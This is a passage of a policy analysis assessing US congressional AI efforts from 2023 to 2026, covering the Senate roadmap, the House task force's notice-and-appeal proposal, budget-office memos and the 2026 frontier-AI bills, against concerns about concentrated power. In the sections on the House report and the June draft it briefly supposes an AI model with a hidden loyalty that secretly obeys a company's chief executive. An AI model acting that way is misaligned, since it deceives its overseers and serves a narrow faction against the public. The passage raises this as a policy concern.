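Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, raised the concern about power concentrated in a few firms at the forum on privacy and liability (*Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman*, 2023). He divided the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He wrote that three firms dominate cloud computing and that a few firms control important parts of chip production. A company that operates in several layers can favour its own products, for instance by charging rival developers more for computing power. He also saw a constitutional danger, because the government could come to depend on a few firms and individuals for critical resources.

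He proposed treating the cloud and model layers somewhat like public utilities. Cloud companies would have to stay out of the layers above, or at least serve every customer on equal terms at published prices. Customers could switch providers more easily, and the government would run its own cloud service.

The closest item in the roadmap is shared computing for researchers. The senators also wanted help for start-ups and a report on federal laws that affect AI innovation, including the ability of "companies of all sizes" to compete. They proposed no obligations for dominant firms. They mentioned "consolidation" only once, when writing about journalism. In their summary of the innovation forum, they wrote that "regulatory roadblocks" might damage competition. The small-business loans they supported would help pay for cloud services, the layer Sitaraman most wanted to regulate.

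At the elections forum, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center recalled that in 2017 bots had sent the Federal Communications Commission millions of comments from fake constituents urging it to repeal its internet rules. He warned that generative AI could do the same to other agencies. This matters for concentrated power because public comment is one of the ordinary checks on agencies. According to Miller, Norden recommended, among other things, that Congress invest in better CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from bots.

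The roadmap does not address fake comments. In its two short paragraphs on elections, the senators encouraged watermarks on AI-generated election content, voluntary protections by companies, and the use of existing toolkits for election officials. Senator Amy Klobuchar had said after the forum that voluntary steps were not enough. She already had a bipartisan bill to ban deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates, but the working group did not include it among the six bills it cited.

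### The shadow report

On May 20, 2024, five days after the roadmap came out, EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates released a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). It lists 206 sources under eleven headings, including immigration, competition and privacy. The groups thought it would be futile to analyse the senators' text in detail, so they set out their own agenda instead.

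They complained that the senators had ignored the threat that AI would "further consolidate concentrated power in Big Tech". In their chapter on competition, they argue that two or three corporations dominate the data, computing power and capital that AI needs, and that partnerships with them are neutralizing challengers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They propose remedies similar to Sitaraman's, plus stricter merger control. In the chapter on democracy, they argue that corporate capture of public infrastructure and government purchasing is a greater threat than deepfakes. They also want police and immigration authorities to suspend their use of AI until it meets "essential safeguards".

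Kak and Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, one of the groups behind the shadow report, warned that the $32 billion could itself concentrate power in the companies that own AI infrastructure, presumably because researchers would spend much of it on those companies' services. Open Markets Institute's *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short* called for antimonopoly law to restructure the largest technology companies. Tech Policy Press found the reaction from civil society almost uniformly negative.

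Some of the criticism goes too far. The groups wrote that concentrated corporate power was "entirely left out of the conversation", but Sitaraman had given the senators a five-page statement on it. They also claimed that the forum on high-impact uses included no critics of police technology, but its guests included Cathy O'Neil and Surya Mattu. The shadow report's own reading list contains O'Neil's book on harmful algorithms and an investigation Mattu co-wrote into racial bias in software that predicts future crimes. The national security forum did include a critic of how the government uses technology on migrants, since Toomey had objected to automated vetting of applicants for immigration benefits.

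The groups' criticisms of the roadmap and of access to the forums are better supported. By their count, 41% of participants had ties to the technology industry. They also say that the public could not watch, organisers told senators not to question the guests, and no transcripts had been published.

### The case for the senators

The senators wrote that the forums were meant to "complement" the usual work of committees, because AI did not fit neatly within any one committee's remit. They did not present the forums as a way to draft a law. After the last forum, Rounds told reporters that it was time for the committees to say what interested them. Schumer called drafting a comprehensive bipartisan law "exceedingly ambitious", according to Fortune (2023).

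Some outsiders accepted at least part of this. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group whose president had spoken at the privacy forum, credited the senators with educating policymakers but thought the roadmap neglected important public interests. *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, described the roadmap as a wish list for committees and added that it "could have been a lot worse".

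The educational purpose explains the vague wording, but it explains the omissions less convincingly. The senators could refer a subject to a committee in a few sentences, as they did for space debris management. They could have asked a committee to consider whether the security agencies still needed their exemptions, without taking a position themselves.

A better defence is that they limited the roadmap to "areas of consensus". A request from two of the 21 guests at a forum was unlikely to qualify, however good the arguments for it.

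### What became law

Congress enacted few of the proposals. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a ban on social scoring, a comprehensive privacy law, the bill on shared computing for researchers or the emergency AI funding. On the day the senators published the roadmap, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections, including Klobuchar's, but the full Senate passed none of them. Schumer lost control of the Senate's agenda when Republicans took the majority in January 2025.

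The clearest success was the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 it has required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The senators had supported considering legislation on this subject. The act imposes duties on individuals and platforms but does not restrict government agencies' use of AI.

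The executive branch met part of Toomey's and Patel's main request for a time. In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, with a framework that prohibited some uses and required risk assessments for others. The roadmap deserves little credit for this, since Biden had ordered the memorandum before the national security forum. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The memorandum's civil liberties mandates are no longer in force either, according to the contractors' guide from Tech Jack Solutions.

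### The roadmap by the five tests

State surveillance does worse in the roadmap than in the NSCAI's report. Apart from social scoring, the senators named it only as something Russia and China promote, so it passes the first test and fails the second. The proposed ban on social scoring passes both because it would apply in the United States, but it fails the third because the senators only asked committees to consider it. Whether the ban would bind the executive depends on a definition the senators did not supply, and it had not become law when the 118th Congress ended.

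The senators touched on the replacement of officials by AI in the roadmap's items on human involvement and autonomous weapons. Writing the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law would bind the executive branch, but the senators only asked committees to assess the idea. They treated the dominance of a few firms mainly as a problem for start-ups and proposed no duties for the dominant firms.

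The roadmap does not mention the risk of a few insiders capturing leading AI systems, and one of its referrals could make that easier. The senators asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. Classification might keep such a system from foreign governments, but it would also leave fewer Americans able to notice if officials misused it.

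## The House Bipartisan Task Force on AI, 2024

House leaders had set up the task force three months before the senators published their roadmap. Its 24 members, half from each party, came from 20 House committees. The chair was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and the co-chair was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The other members ranged from Darrell Issa, a conservative from California, to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive from New York.

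On December 17, 2024, the task force published a 273-page report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations (85 according to the co-chairs' cover letter). The members adopted the recommendations unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. The report was meant to be more practical than the Senate's roadmap. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the roadmap as a starting point for further discussion and the House report as a starting point for policy in the next Congress.

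The task force's work ended when it delivered the report. Ami Bera, a Democratic member, hoped that House leaders would keep it going or turn it into a select subcommittee. Obernolte told reporters that the task force's future was unclear, and that the report would be effective only if future Congresses implemented some of its recommendations. No group of members was left with responsibility for getting them implemented.

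### Whom the members heard

The members met more than 100 experts, and an appendix lists their events. Civil rights groups were among the guests. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said the guests included her, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO. Ballantyne had also attended two of the Senate forums. Wiley thanked Lieu and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, for making sure that the task force duly considered civil rights. Some members also gathered evidence on their own. Bera, for example, asked healthcare organisations for information.

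*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), a set of fifteen responses collected in the days after publication, is the best public guide to what these groups cared about. The civil rights groups wrote mostly about discrimination: software that wrongly denies people health care, rejects their mortgages or helps to jail them for crimes they did not commit. Cody Venzke of the ACLU mentioned "supercharged surveillance", and Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, worried about face recognition at scale. None of the fifteen mentioned the intelligence agencies. People responding to a report tend to write about what is in it, so this is imperfect evidence of what they said in the meetings. Still, it suggests that the task force faced less pressure over the security agencies than the senators had, when Toomey and Patel focused their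 statements on them.

### Notice, appeal and human review

The strongest check on the executive is in the chapter on government use of AI. The members recommended that when AI has substantially shaped an agency's decision about someone, the agency should tell that person so in plain language and offer an appeal and an independent review by a human.

Suppose an agency uses software to score claims for disability benefits, and an official rejects a claim that scored badly. Today the claimant might receive a letter that gives a medical reason and doesn't mention the software. Under the proposal, the claimant would learn that a score had influenced the decision and could argue that the score was wrong. A person would then review the claim again. These steps depend on each other, because claimants can't contest a score they don't know about, and an appeal achieves little if the same software decides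 it.

The House members went further than the NSCAI and the senators by describing a procedure that a court could enforce if Congress wrote it into law. The NSCAI had only wanted two agencies to check whether people learn of AI's role, and the senators proposed nothing on challenges.

The proposal has weak points. If the agency itself judges whether AI "substantially" shaped a decision, it has a reason to say no. Officials who approve almost everything the software suggests may sincerely believe the decisions are their own. Reviews also need staff, and agencies often automate tasks because they are short-staffed.

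A more basic limit is that the procedure starts with a decision that an agency can notify someone about, and someone the agency only watches receives no such decision. The proposal could help a traveller who was refused a visa, but not someone on a list of protesters.

It does bear on the second of the four concerns, the loss of officials who could refuse orders. Human reviewers could overrule a system that might otherwise run without them. But they would act only when somebody appealed, so they could correct a wrong refusal of benefits only after the fact, whereas an official who refuses an unlawful order prevents the harm.

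In the rest of the chapter, the members call for openness and encourage agencies to use more AI. Kudrin and colleagues report that the members wanted agencies to disclose their data, their software, and how they develop and use models. If privacy or national security prevented an agency from releasing data, it could describe how it collected the data instead. The members noted that 20 of the 23 agencies in a Government Accountability Office survey already used AI, and that no single source offered comprehensive guidance on using it responsibly. They also saw AI as a way to modernise the government's computers, since 80% of federal spending on information technology goes to maintaining outdated systems.

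### Errors and intentions

In the chapter on civil rights and civil liberties, the members treated the danger mainly as flawed or biased output, and traced bias to skewed, incomplete or unrepresentative data. They recommended that people stay involved in highly consequential decisions, that agencies understand how AI can discriminate and guard against it, and that each sector's regulators have enough expertise and resources. They also recommended that people affected by a system be able to find out about it, and that developers work on technical standards to reduce biased decisions. The members discussed police use of face recognition, but referred police use of AI to other committees.

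These remedies suit a system that makes mistakes. For example, face recognition software can match the wrong man to a robbery. Better training data makes that error less likely, and a careful detective may catch it before the arrest.

They do much less about a system that does exactly what officials want. An agency could film a lawful protest, correctly identify everyone there, and pass the names to officials who open tax audits. Its system could have representative training data and the same error rate for every racial group, and a person could check every match. The agency could follow most of the chapter's advice and still be punishing people for their politics, and a more accurate system would make the abuse worse. A rule about purpose, such as a warrant requirement or a ban on identifying people at political gatherings, would help if an outside body could enforce it.

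The distinction is not always sharp. The recommendation on discrimination would apply if officials deliberately used AI to single out one ethnic group, and human involvement can restrain a deliberate abuse if the human objects. But the recommendation on human involvement is about people who "identify and remedy" a machine's flaws, and a reviewer with that job has no reason to question the machine's purpose.

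The members had a principled reason for their emphasis, since in several chapters they chose to address demonstrable harms and leave speculative ones aside. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, praised them for it, and the ACLU also approved of responding to "real – not speculative" harms. Wrongful arrests after false face recognition matches were already on record, but so were the dossiers on racial justice protesters that Patel had described to the senators a year earlier. The preference for demonstrable harms explains why the report doesn't cover secretly loyal AI, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of rules on political surveillance.

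One proposal could even increase the state's reach. According to NOTUS, the members recommended a national system for verifying identity to defend against deepfakes. Bill Foster, a Democratic member, argued that a secure digital ID would also have prevented much of the fraud in pandemic relief, which he put at $60 billion to $120 billion. He hoped that the new Department of Government Efficiency would take up the idea. A reliable ID would protect people against impersonators, but a single identifier would also make it easier to link different agencies' records. Whether it strengthened surveillance would depend on what the law let agencies link to it.

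### National security

The members began the national security chapter with the premise that AI can both protect and harm the country. They wrote at length about China and said its lower standards for turning AI into weapons raised "grave concerns". They also wanted American forces to be able to use AI anywhere, even where an enemy is jamming or attacking their systems.

The task force relies mainly on Congress to check the Pentagon. It recommended "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons and urged the House Armed Services Committee to take the lead, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. It listed briefings, hearings and letters as methods, with witnesses from inside and outside the government, and said these exchanges should account for how much legislators' knowledge of AI varies. Its other recommendations were more AI training at the Pentagon and international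 cooperation on acceptable military uses.

Oversight of this kind can matter a good deal because the Armed Services Committee can subpoena witnesses and hold back money. But the committee already had those powers before the task force reported, and the recommendation doesn't require it to use them. Committees also tend to examine a president of the other party more eagerly than one of their own, and when the report came out, Republicans were about to control the White House and both chambers of Congress.

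The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy is a departmental directive, so under oversight alone the Pentagon could change it first and explain the change afterwards. The senators had at least asked committees to assess whether parts of the policy should become law.

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute thought the task force had focused on the wrong area. She pointed out that the annual defence bill had passed both chambers that same week, with provisions to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI and entrench private suppliers there. She considered defence one of the sectors most in need of attention because AI faced the fewest legislative obstacles there.

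### Large firms as a problem for small ones

The report has a chapter on small business but none on competition. The members recognised that start-up costs make it hard for small AI companies to compete with large ones, and that freely available models can offset some of the cost. They recommended help with AI literacy, a closer look at the resources small firms lack, and lighter compliance burdens. Like the Senate roadmap, these recommendations would help small companies without restricting large ones.

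The task force's chapter on open and closed systems may do more to address the third concern, control of AI by a few firms. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's permission. The members weighed the benefits of publishing weights against the risk of misuse by criminals and foreign adversaries. They did not conclude that restrictions were appropriate, though they left room for some later. That allows for an alternative to the largest companies but does not guarantee one, since somebody still has to pay to train and run an open model.

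Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, was surprised that competition policy appeared only in an appendix of the task force's report. She considered market dominance in chips, computing power, data and talent a threat to both national security and innovation. Her colleague Claire Kelloway found the same gap in the chapter on agriculture. A few agribusiness companies control the data behind AI tools for farmers, and Kelloway argued that they profit by steering farmers towards their own products.

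### Fifteen subjects for later

The appendix that Radsch mentioned lists 15 subjects that the members had not fully explored. They include competition policy, law enforcement, the intelligence community and election integrity, which all matter for concentrated power. Others have little to do with it, such as supply chains and environmental impact, which Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) mentions, and export controls and transportation, which Fox News mentions.

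The members encouraged their colleagues, "committees of jurisdiction, and future congresses" to keep investigating. These referrals are weak because they set no dates and gave no committee a specific question.

The report does discuss some of the subjects on its deferred list. The members discussed face recognition, and in the chapter on synthetic media they named political interference as a risk. But some of them considered the deferred subjects urgent. Colorado Politics' *US House task force releases report on AI regulation* (2024), which covered the launch, quoted a Democratic representative from Colorado who counted election integrity among the serious threats from AI.

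Lack of time is the simplest explanation, but it does not account for the members' choice of subjects. They had ten months, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024). It was an election year and they had no dedicated budget, so they could not have covered everything. They did, however, cover soil mapping and the use of AI in commodities trading.

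Committee jurisdiction is a better explanation. The Judiciary Committee is responsible for policing and competition law, the Intelligence Committee for the spy agencies and the House Administration Committee for federal elections. Committees dislike having others write their policy. However, agriculture, health care and financial services also belong to powerful committees, and each of them got a chapter. The task force also had members from the committees concerned. Lieu, Issa, Ben Cline and Laurel Lee all sat on Judiciary, and Lee chaired the subcommittee on elections. The explanation is strongest for the intelligence agencies, because much of what they do with AI is classified and the task force could not compel them to discuss it.

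The remaining possibility is that members left out whatever divided them because they needed to agree. Lieu's record supports this. In 2022 he and three other Democrats, including Yvette Clarke, who also joined the task force, introduced a bill to require police to get a warrant before using face recognition to identify someone. At least two members, one of them the co-chair, therefore favoured the kind of rule about purpose that the civil rights chapter lacks. On elections, NOTUS notes that some of the most conservative Republicans distrusted government efforts against misinformation and the agencies behind them.

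Consensus filtered out more than civil liberties concerns. The members also postponed a decision that much of the industry wanted on preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. They set out the options and recommended a study. They largely held back on copyright because the courts were still hearing cases. This pattern fits a group avoiding its own disagreements better than one trying to protect the executive.

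Without drafts or minutes, nobody outside the task force can be sure why the report treats police, elections, the intelligence agencies and competition policy as it does. Disagreement seems the most likely reason for police and elections, and limited access seems the most likely reason for the intelligence agencies. There is too little evidence to choose an explanation for competition policy.

For most of the task force's ten months, neither party knew who would be president in 2025. Forethought expects people to accept checks on power in roughly this situation, so the timing should have helped proposals to limit the executive. The notice-and-appeal proposal is consistent with that argument, but the uncertainty was evidently not enough to produce limits on the police or the intelligence agencies.

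### Praise from both sides

The report pleased organisations that seldom agree. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) welcomed findings that "closely align" with its own call for sector-specific, risk-based regulation. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, praised the report in the Center for American Progress' *CAP Commends Bipartisan Report on Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*. She emphasised that government agencies should be "exemplars of AI's responsible use", and commended both parties' good faith at a time when technology executives were "starting to call the shots in Washington".

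They could both be satisfied partly because they were praising different chapters. Three other readers drew different lessons from the chapter on preemption. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought it showed the benefits of replacing state laws with a national framework. The ACLU's Venzke concluded from it that Congress should avoid cutting off the states. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the task force "completely punts" on the issue, and feared that this would make its other recommendations irrelevant. Obernolte returned to preemption in his 2026 draft law.

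Most critics thought the members had described harms well but done too little about them. Brennan found "few meaningful policy recommendations", and Venzke wanted more concrete action. Wiley asked for regular testing, assessments and a ban on biased AI. Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted mandatory impact assessments before deployment, which the NSCAI had proposed for the security agencies almost four years earlier. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, objected that the task force preferred to deal with harms after they happened.

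Such praise is some evidence that the report was hard to dismiss as partisan. But the notice-and-appeal proposal wouldn't require the Chamber or its members to do anything, so the Chamber's approval is little evidence of whether a president would accept the proposal.

### What became of the guidance

When the members wrote the report, agencies were already under rules quite similar to their notice-and-appeal proposal. The White House budget office had issued these rules in March 2024 as memo M-24-10, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The memo did not cover national security systems, and Toomey and Patel wanted to extend its safeguards to the security agencies.

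M-24-10 applied its strictest requirements to "rights-impacting" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or access to services. An agency had to assess such a system, test it in realistic conditions and get an evaluation from an office that had not built it. The agency then had to notify people of decisions against them and give them a way to reach a person. Unless they obtained an extension or a waiver, agencies had to comply or stop using the system by December 1, 2024, sixteen days before the House report came out.

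Three days after revoking the executive order in January 2025, President Trump told the budget office to revise the memo. Its replacement, M-25-21, appeared on April 3 and kept much of the structure. "High-impact" AI replaced the earlier categories, and agencies must still test these systems, assess their effects, monitor them and train the people who run them. The presumed high-impact uses include many in law enforcement, such as identifying suspects by their faces. But the new memo does not separately require agencies to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, and it no longer includes the option of asking for a human decision from the start.

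| | House proposal, December 2024 | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the person affected | Yes, in plain language | Yes, after an adverse decision | No separate requirement |
| Appeal to a human being | Yes, with independent review | Yes, where practicable | Yes, "when appropriate" |
| Choice of a human decision from the start | Not part of the proposal | Yes, where practicable | No |
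| Legal form | Recommendation to Congress | Budget office memo | Budget office memo |
| What happened to it | Apparently not enacted | Replaced after about a year | Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the safeguards |

The task force had good reason to put notice first, and losing it matters more than its one row in the table suggests. A person may still have a right to human review under M-25-21 but never use it, because they can't tell from the agency's letter that software was involved.

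Congress had some control over these memos. In her response to the report, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, reminded the incoming administration that a 2020 law had required the budget office to issue the guidance that became M-24-10. The law helps explain why Trump's officials replaced the memo instead of cancelling it. But the law left most of the content to the budget office, so both versions were compatible with it.

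The notice-and-appeal proposal would have closed that gap by putting the procedure into a statute, but Congress does not appear to have enacted it. A bipartisan Senate bill with similar terms, the Transparent Automated Governance Act, expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025, less than three weeks after the House task force reported. A qualified right to human review seems to remain in 2026, but the budget office created it by memo and can withdraw it the same way.

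### How the four concerns fared

The concern about state surveillance passes the first two tests because the members named it and discussed American police. It fails the third because they referred police use to other committees and listed the intelligence community as a topic for later. The notice-and-appeal proposal passes the third test and would pass the fourth if it became law, but it covers individual decisions, gives little protection against being watched, and fails the fifth test.

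The same proposal is the closest any of the three bodies came to a general safeguard against AI replacing officials. The members wanted human beings to keep the power to reverse an agency's decisions because software makes errors, but they did not mention that officials might refuse orders. On control by a few firms, they acknowledged that small companies face difficulty, but they proposed no duty for large ones and left competition policy to a future Congress. The report omits the capture of leading AI systems by a few insiders, so that concern fails the first test. This omission was harder to excuse by December 2024 than it had been for the NSCAI, though none of the fifteen outside responses raised the concern either.

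## The 2026 draft law and the calls for a new commission

Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force, worked on two large pieces of AI legislation in the spring of 2026. On April 27 he and his former co-chair, Ted Lieu, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act. On June 4 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Sponsors publish a discussion draft for comment before they formally introduce a bill.

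The April bill is much gentler on AI companies than the June draft. Both would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Under the April bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), companies would not have to share data with CAISI, and no agency could use what they did share to regulate them. The June draft would give CAISI a part in enforcing binding rules. The April bill would authorise $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2027, while the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years. CAISI's current budget is $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

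### What the June draft would require

The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the duties of "large frontier developers", the companies with more than $500 million in revenue that build the most advanced models. Each would have to publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The plan would also cover how the company protects its model weights and how it decides to deploy a model, including for internal use. Companies would report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

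CAISI would license private auditors, and each large developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the company's plan was good enough and whether the company was following it. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that wasn't independent.

These are the first specific duties on the largest AI firms in any of the texts so far, but they are meant to improve safety and would not reduce the firms' control over AI. For everyone else, the draft mainly offers public computing power for researchers and small companies, which the NSCAI and the senators also wanted.

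The draft does slightly more about the capture of AI systems by insiders. A company's plan would have to cover internal deployment, where a hidden loyalty would probably start, and AI companies could not retaliate against employees who report violations of federal AI law. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the catastrophic risks as cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over AI. An engineer who reported that a model secretly obeyed the chief executive would be protected only if the hidden loyalty broke a federal AI law, for example because the company's published plan had ruled it out.

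**Preemption.** For three years after enactment, the draft would override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models. Trahan's office says these include a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. States could still regulate how people use AI, so a state law that limits police use of face recognition would probably survive. General state laws on subjects such as civil rights and consumer privacy would also stay in force. The draft would make safety rules like those already passed in California, New York and Illinois national, and state attorneys general would help enforce them.

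### Government use in the two texts

According to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*, the task force found that improper use of AI by agencies endangers privacy, security and the equal treatment of citizens. Its main remedy was notice, appeal and human review. Obernolte's summary of the June draft lists none of these. It also lists no duty on agencies to disclose their data and software, no limit on police or intelligence agencies, and nothing on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

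In three places, the draft addresses the federal government's use of AI or its possible abuse of power over AI.

The draft would have the Government Accountability Office evaluate agencies' progress in adopting AI, as part of a report on laws that hinder AI. This is the closest the draft comes to the task force's chapter on government use. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes the draft as calling for accountability in government adoption of AI. But an audit of adoption progress mainly measures whether agencies use enough AI, and an agency could score well while using AI unlawfully.

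The commerce secretary would study how the government pressures AI companies to moderate content or limit expression, and would recommend legislation to give people redress against unlawful censorship. This study comes closer than anything else in the draft to the concern about state enforcement, because it covers a danger from American officials and one of them would have a specific task. However, the secretary belongs to the administration whose conduct he would examine, and he would only have to write a report.

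The third provision covers contractors, consultants and fellows who work temporarily on AI for an agency. Before they start, each worker and the head of the agency would have to certify that the worker will not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning work so closely tied to public authority that only government employees should do it. This could stop a technology company's staff from taking over an official's job. The draft has no matching rule for software, so an agency could still let the company's AI system make decisions that the company's staff could not.

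Obernolte may have left government use out of the June draft because he had already covered it in the April bill. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) describes that bill as a package of more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many based on the task force's recommendations. One of its six parts covers federal standards for AI, an AI officer in each agency, a council of those officers and reports by the Government Accountability Office. No heading in that part mentions notice, appeal or human review, though the federal standards might include them. An AI officer could stop a badly designed system but would still work for the head of the agency that wanted it.

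### Where the legislation stands

The June draft had three Republican and three Democratic backers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy can last only "if it's written by both parties". Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the backers, called the text "an encouraging first step" in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*.

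Six members supported the draft, but this did not win over their parties. The plan to override state laws had already caused Trahan significant trouble, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a one-party body that House Democrats created in December 2025, rejected the draft as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Lieu was one of the commission's co-chairs, and other Democrats from the bipartisan task force had "key roles", according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). The White House had different doubts, as it was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Many observers therefore expected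 the draft to fail in committee or in the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026).

On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among five original cosponsors. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It keeps the draft's audits, incident reports and risk plans, which are all duties on companies, and scales them to the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

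The April bill is further from becoming law. GovInfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to seven committees the day it was introduced. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) called it "something of a placeholder" until the next Congress. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

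### Pressure in the autumn

Members of both parties grew impatient for AI legislation in September. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). The two chambers had dozens of AI bills before them (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

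Much of the alarm was about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing this research. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, responded with a bill that would direct CAISI to track how far AI is improving itself, according to Whitesides's office.

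In November the Democrats won both chambers. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up AI guardrails quickly in the new Congress. Several of the ideas were for a new body.

### The proposed bodies

Baird, the former Commerce Department adviser, proposed a commission that would include the leaders of the congressional committees for technology, commerce and national security, along with former officials, AI developers and other companies, public interest representatives and independent experts. She did not list the judiciary committees, which oversee the FBI and much of surveillance law.

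Baird's four questions mostly concern what government should be able to do. The commission would ask what capacity the government needs to evaluate AI, how fast it can build that capacity, and what emergency action it could take in the meantime. Baird raises the question of capacity partly because CAISI belongs to an agency that writes voluntary standards and doesn't regulate. The commission would also recommend audits and enforcement for companies, and design channels for sharing information between developers and the government, among agencies, and with allies. Baird also wants international agreements that include China. She hoped that Congress would start at once, so that the new Congress could legislate by spring. She cited the inquiries into the intelligence agencies after the Cold War and after September 11 as models.

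The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats where Baird is a senior fellow, has made a narrower proposal. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents automated AI research as a potential threat to the world, urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint select committee is a temporary committee with members from both chambers. Unlike a commission, it is run by sitting legislators, who can take its conclusions directly into bills. The resolution that creates the committee sets its size, party balance, remit and power to compel evidence, so Congress could tell a committee on automated research to examine the government's own projects as well as those of companies.

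Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, similarly called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in late September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona gave more detail in a letter to the leaders of both parties. His committee would have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power, and a duty to recommend legislation (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). It would assess risks to privacy, civil rights and elections, among many other subjects.

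After the election, the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. On November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He warned of "even more massive concentrations of wealth" and suggested a select committee with real power and resources (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He also hoped the committee would position Democrats "as the party Americans trust", which is an odd aim for a body whose value depends on not looking partisan.

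Van Hollen replied by proposing a bipartisan joint committee. He wanted the American people, "not a small handful of tech leaders", to decide how AI is governed (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also endorsed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bipartisan competition bill. Both senators therefore raised the concern about control by a few firms more directly than the House task force had.

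One proposal is already a bill with sponsors in both parties and both chambers. MeriTalk's *House Companion Proposal Aims to Launch Commission to Study AI* (2026) describes the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which would create a commission on AI and the economy. Obernolte and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, lead it in the House. Its Senate sponsors are Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, who helped run the Insight Forums. The commission would send Congress an interim report within seven months and a second report later. It would also study federal use of AI, but this is again described as "adoption".

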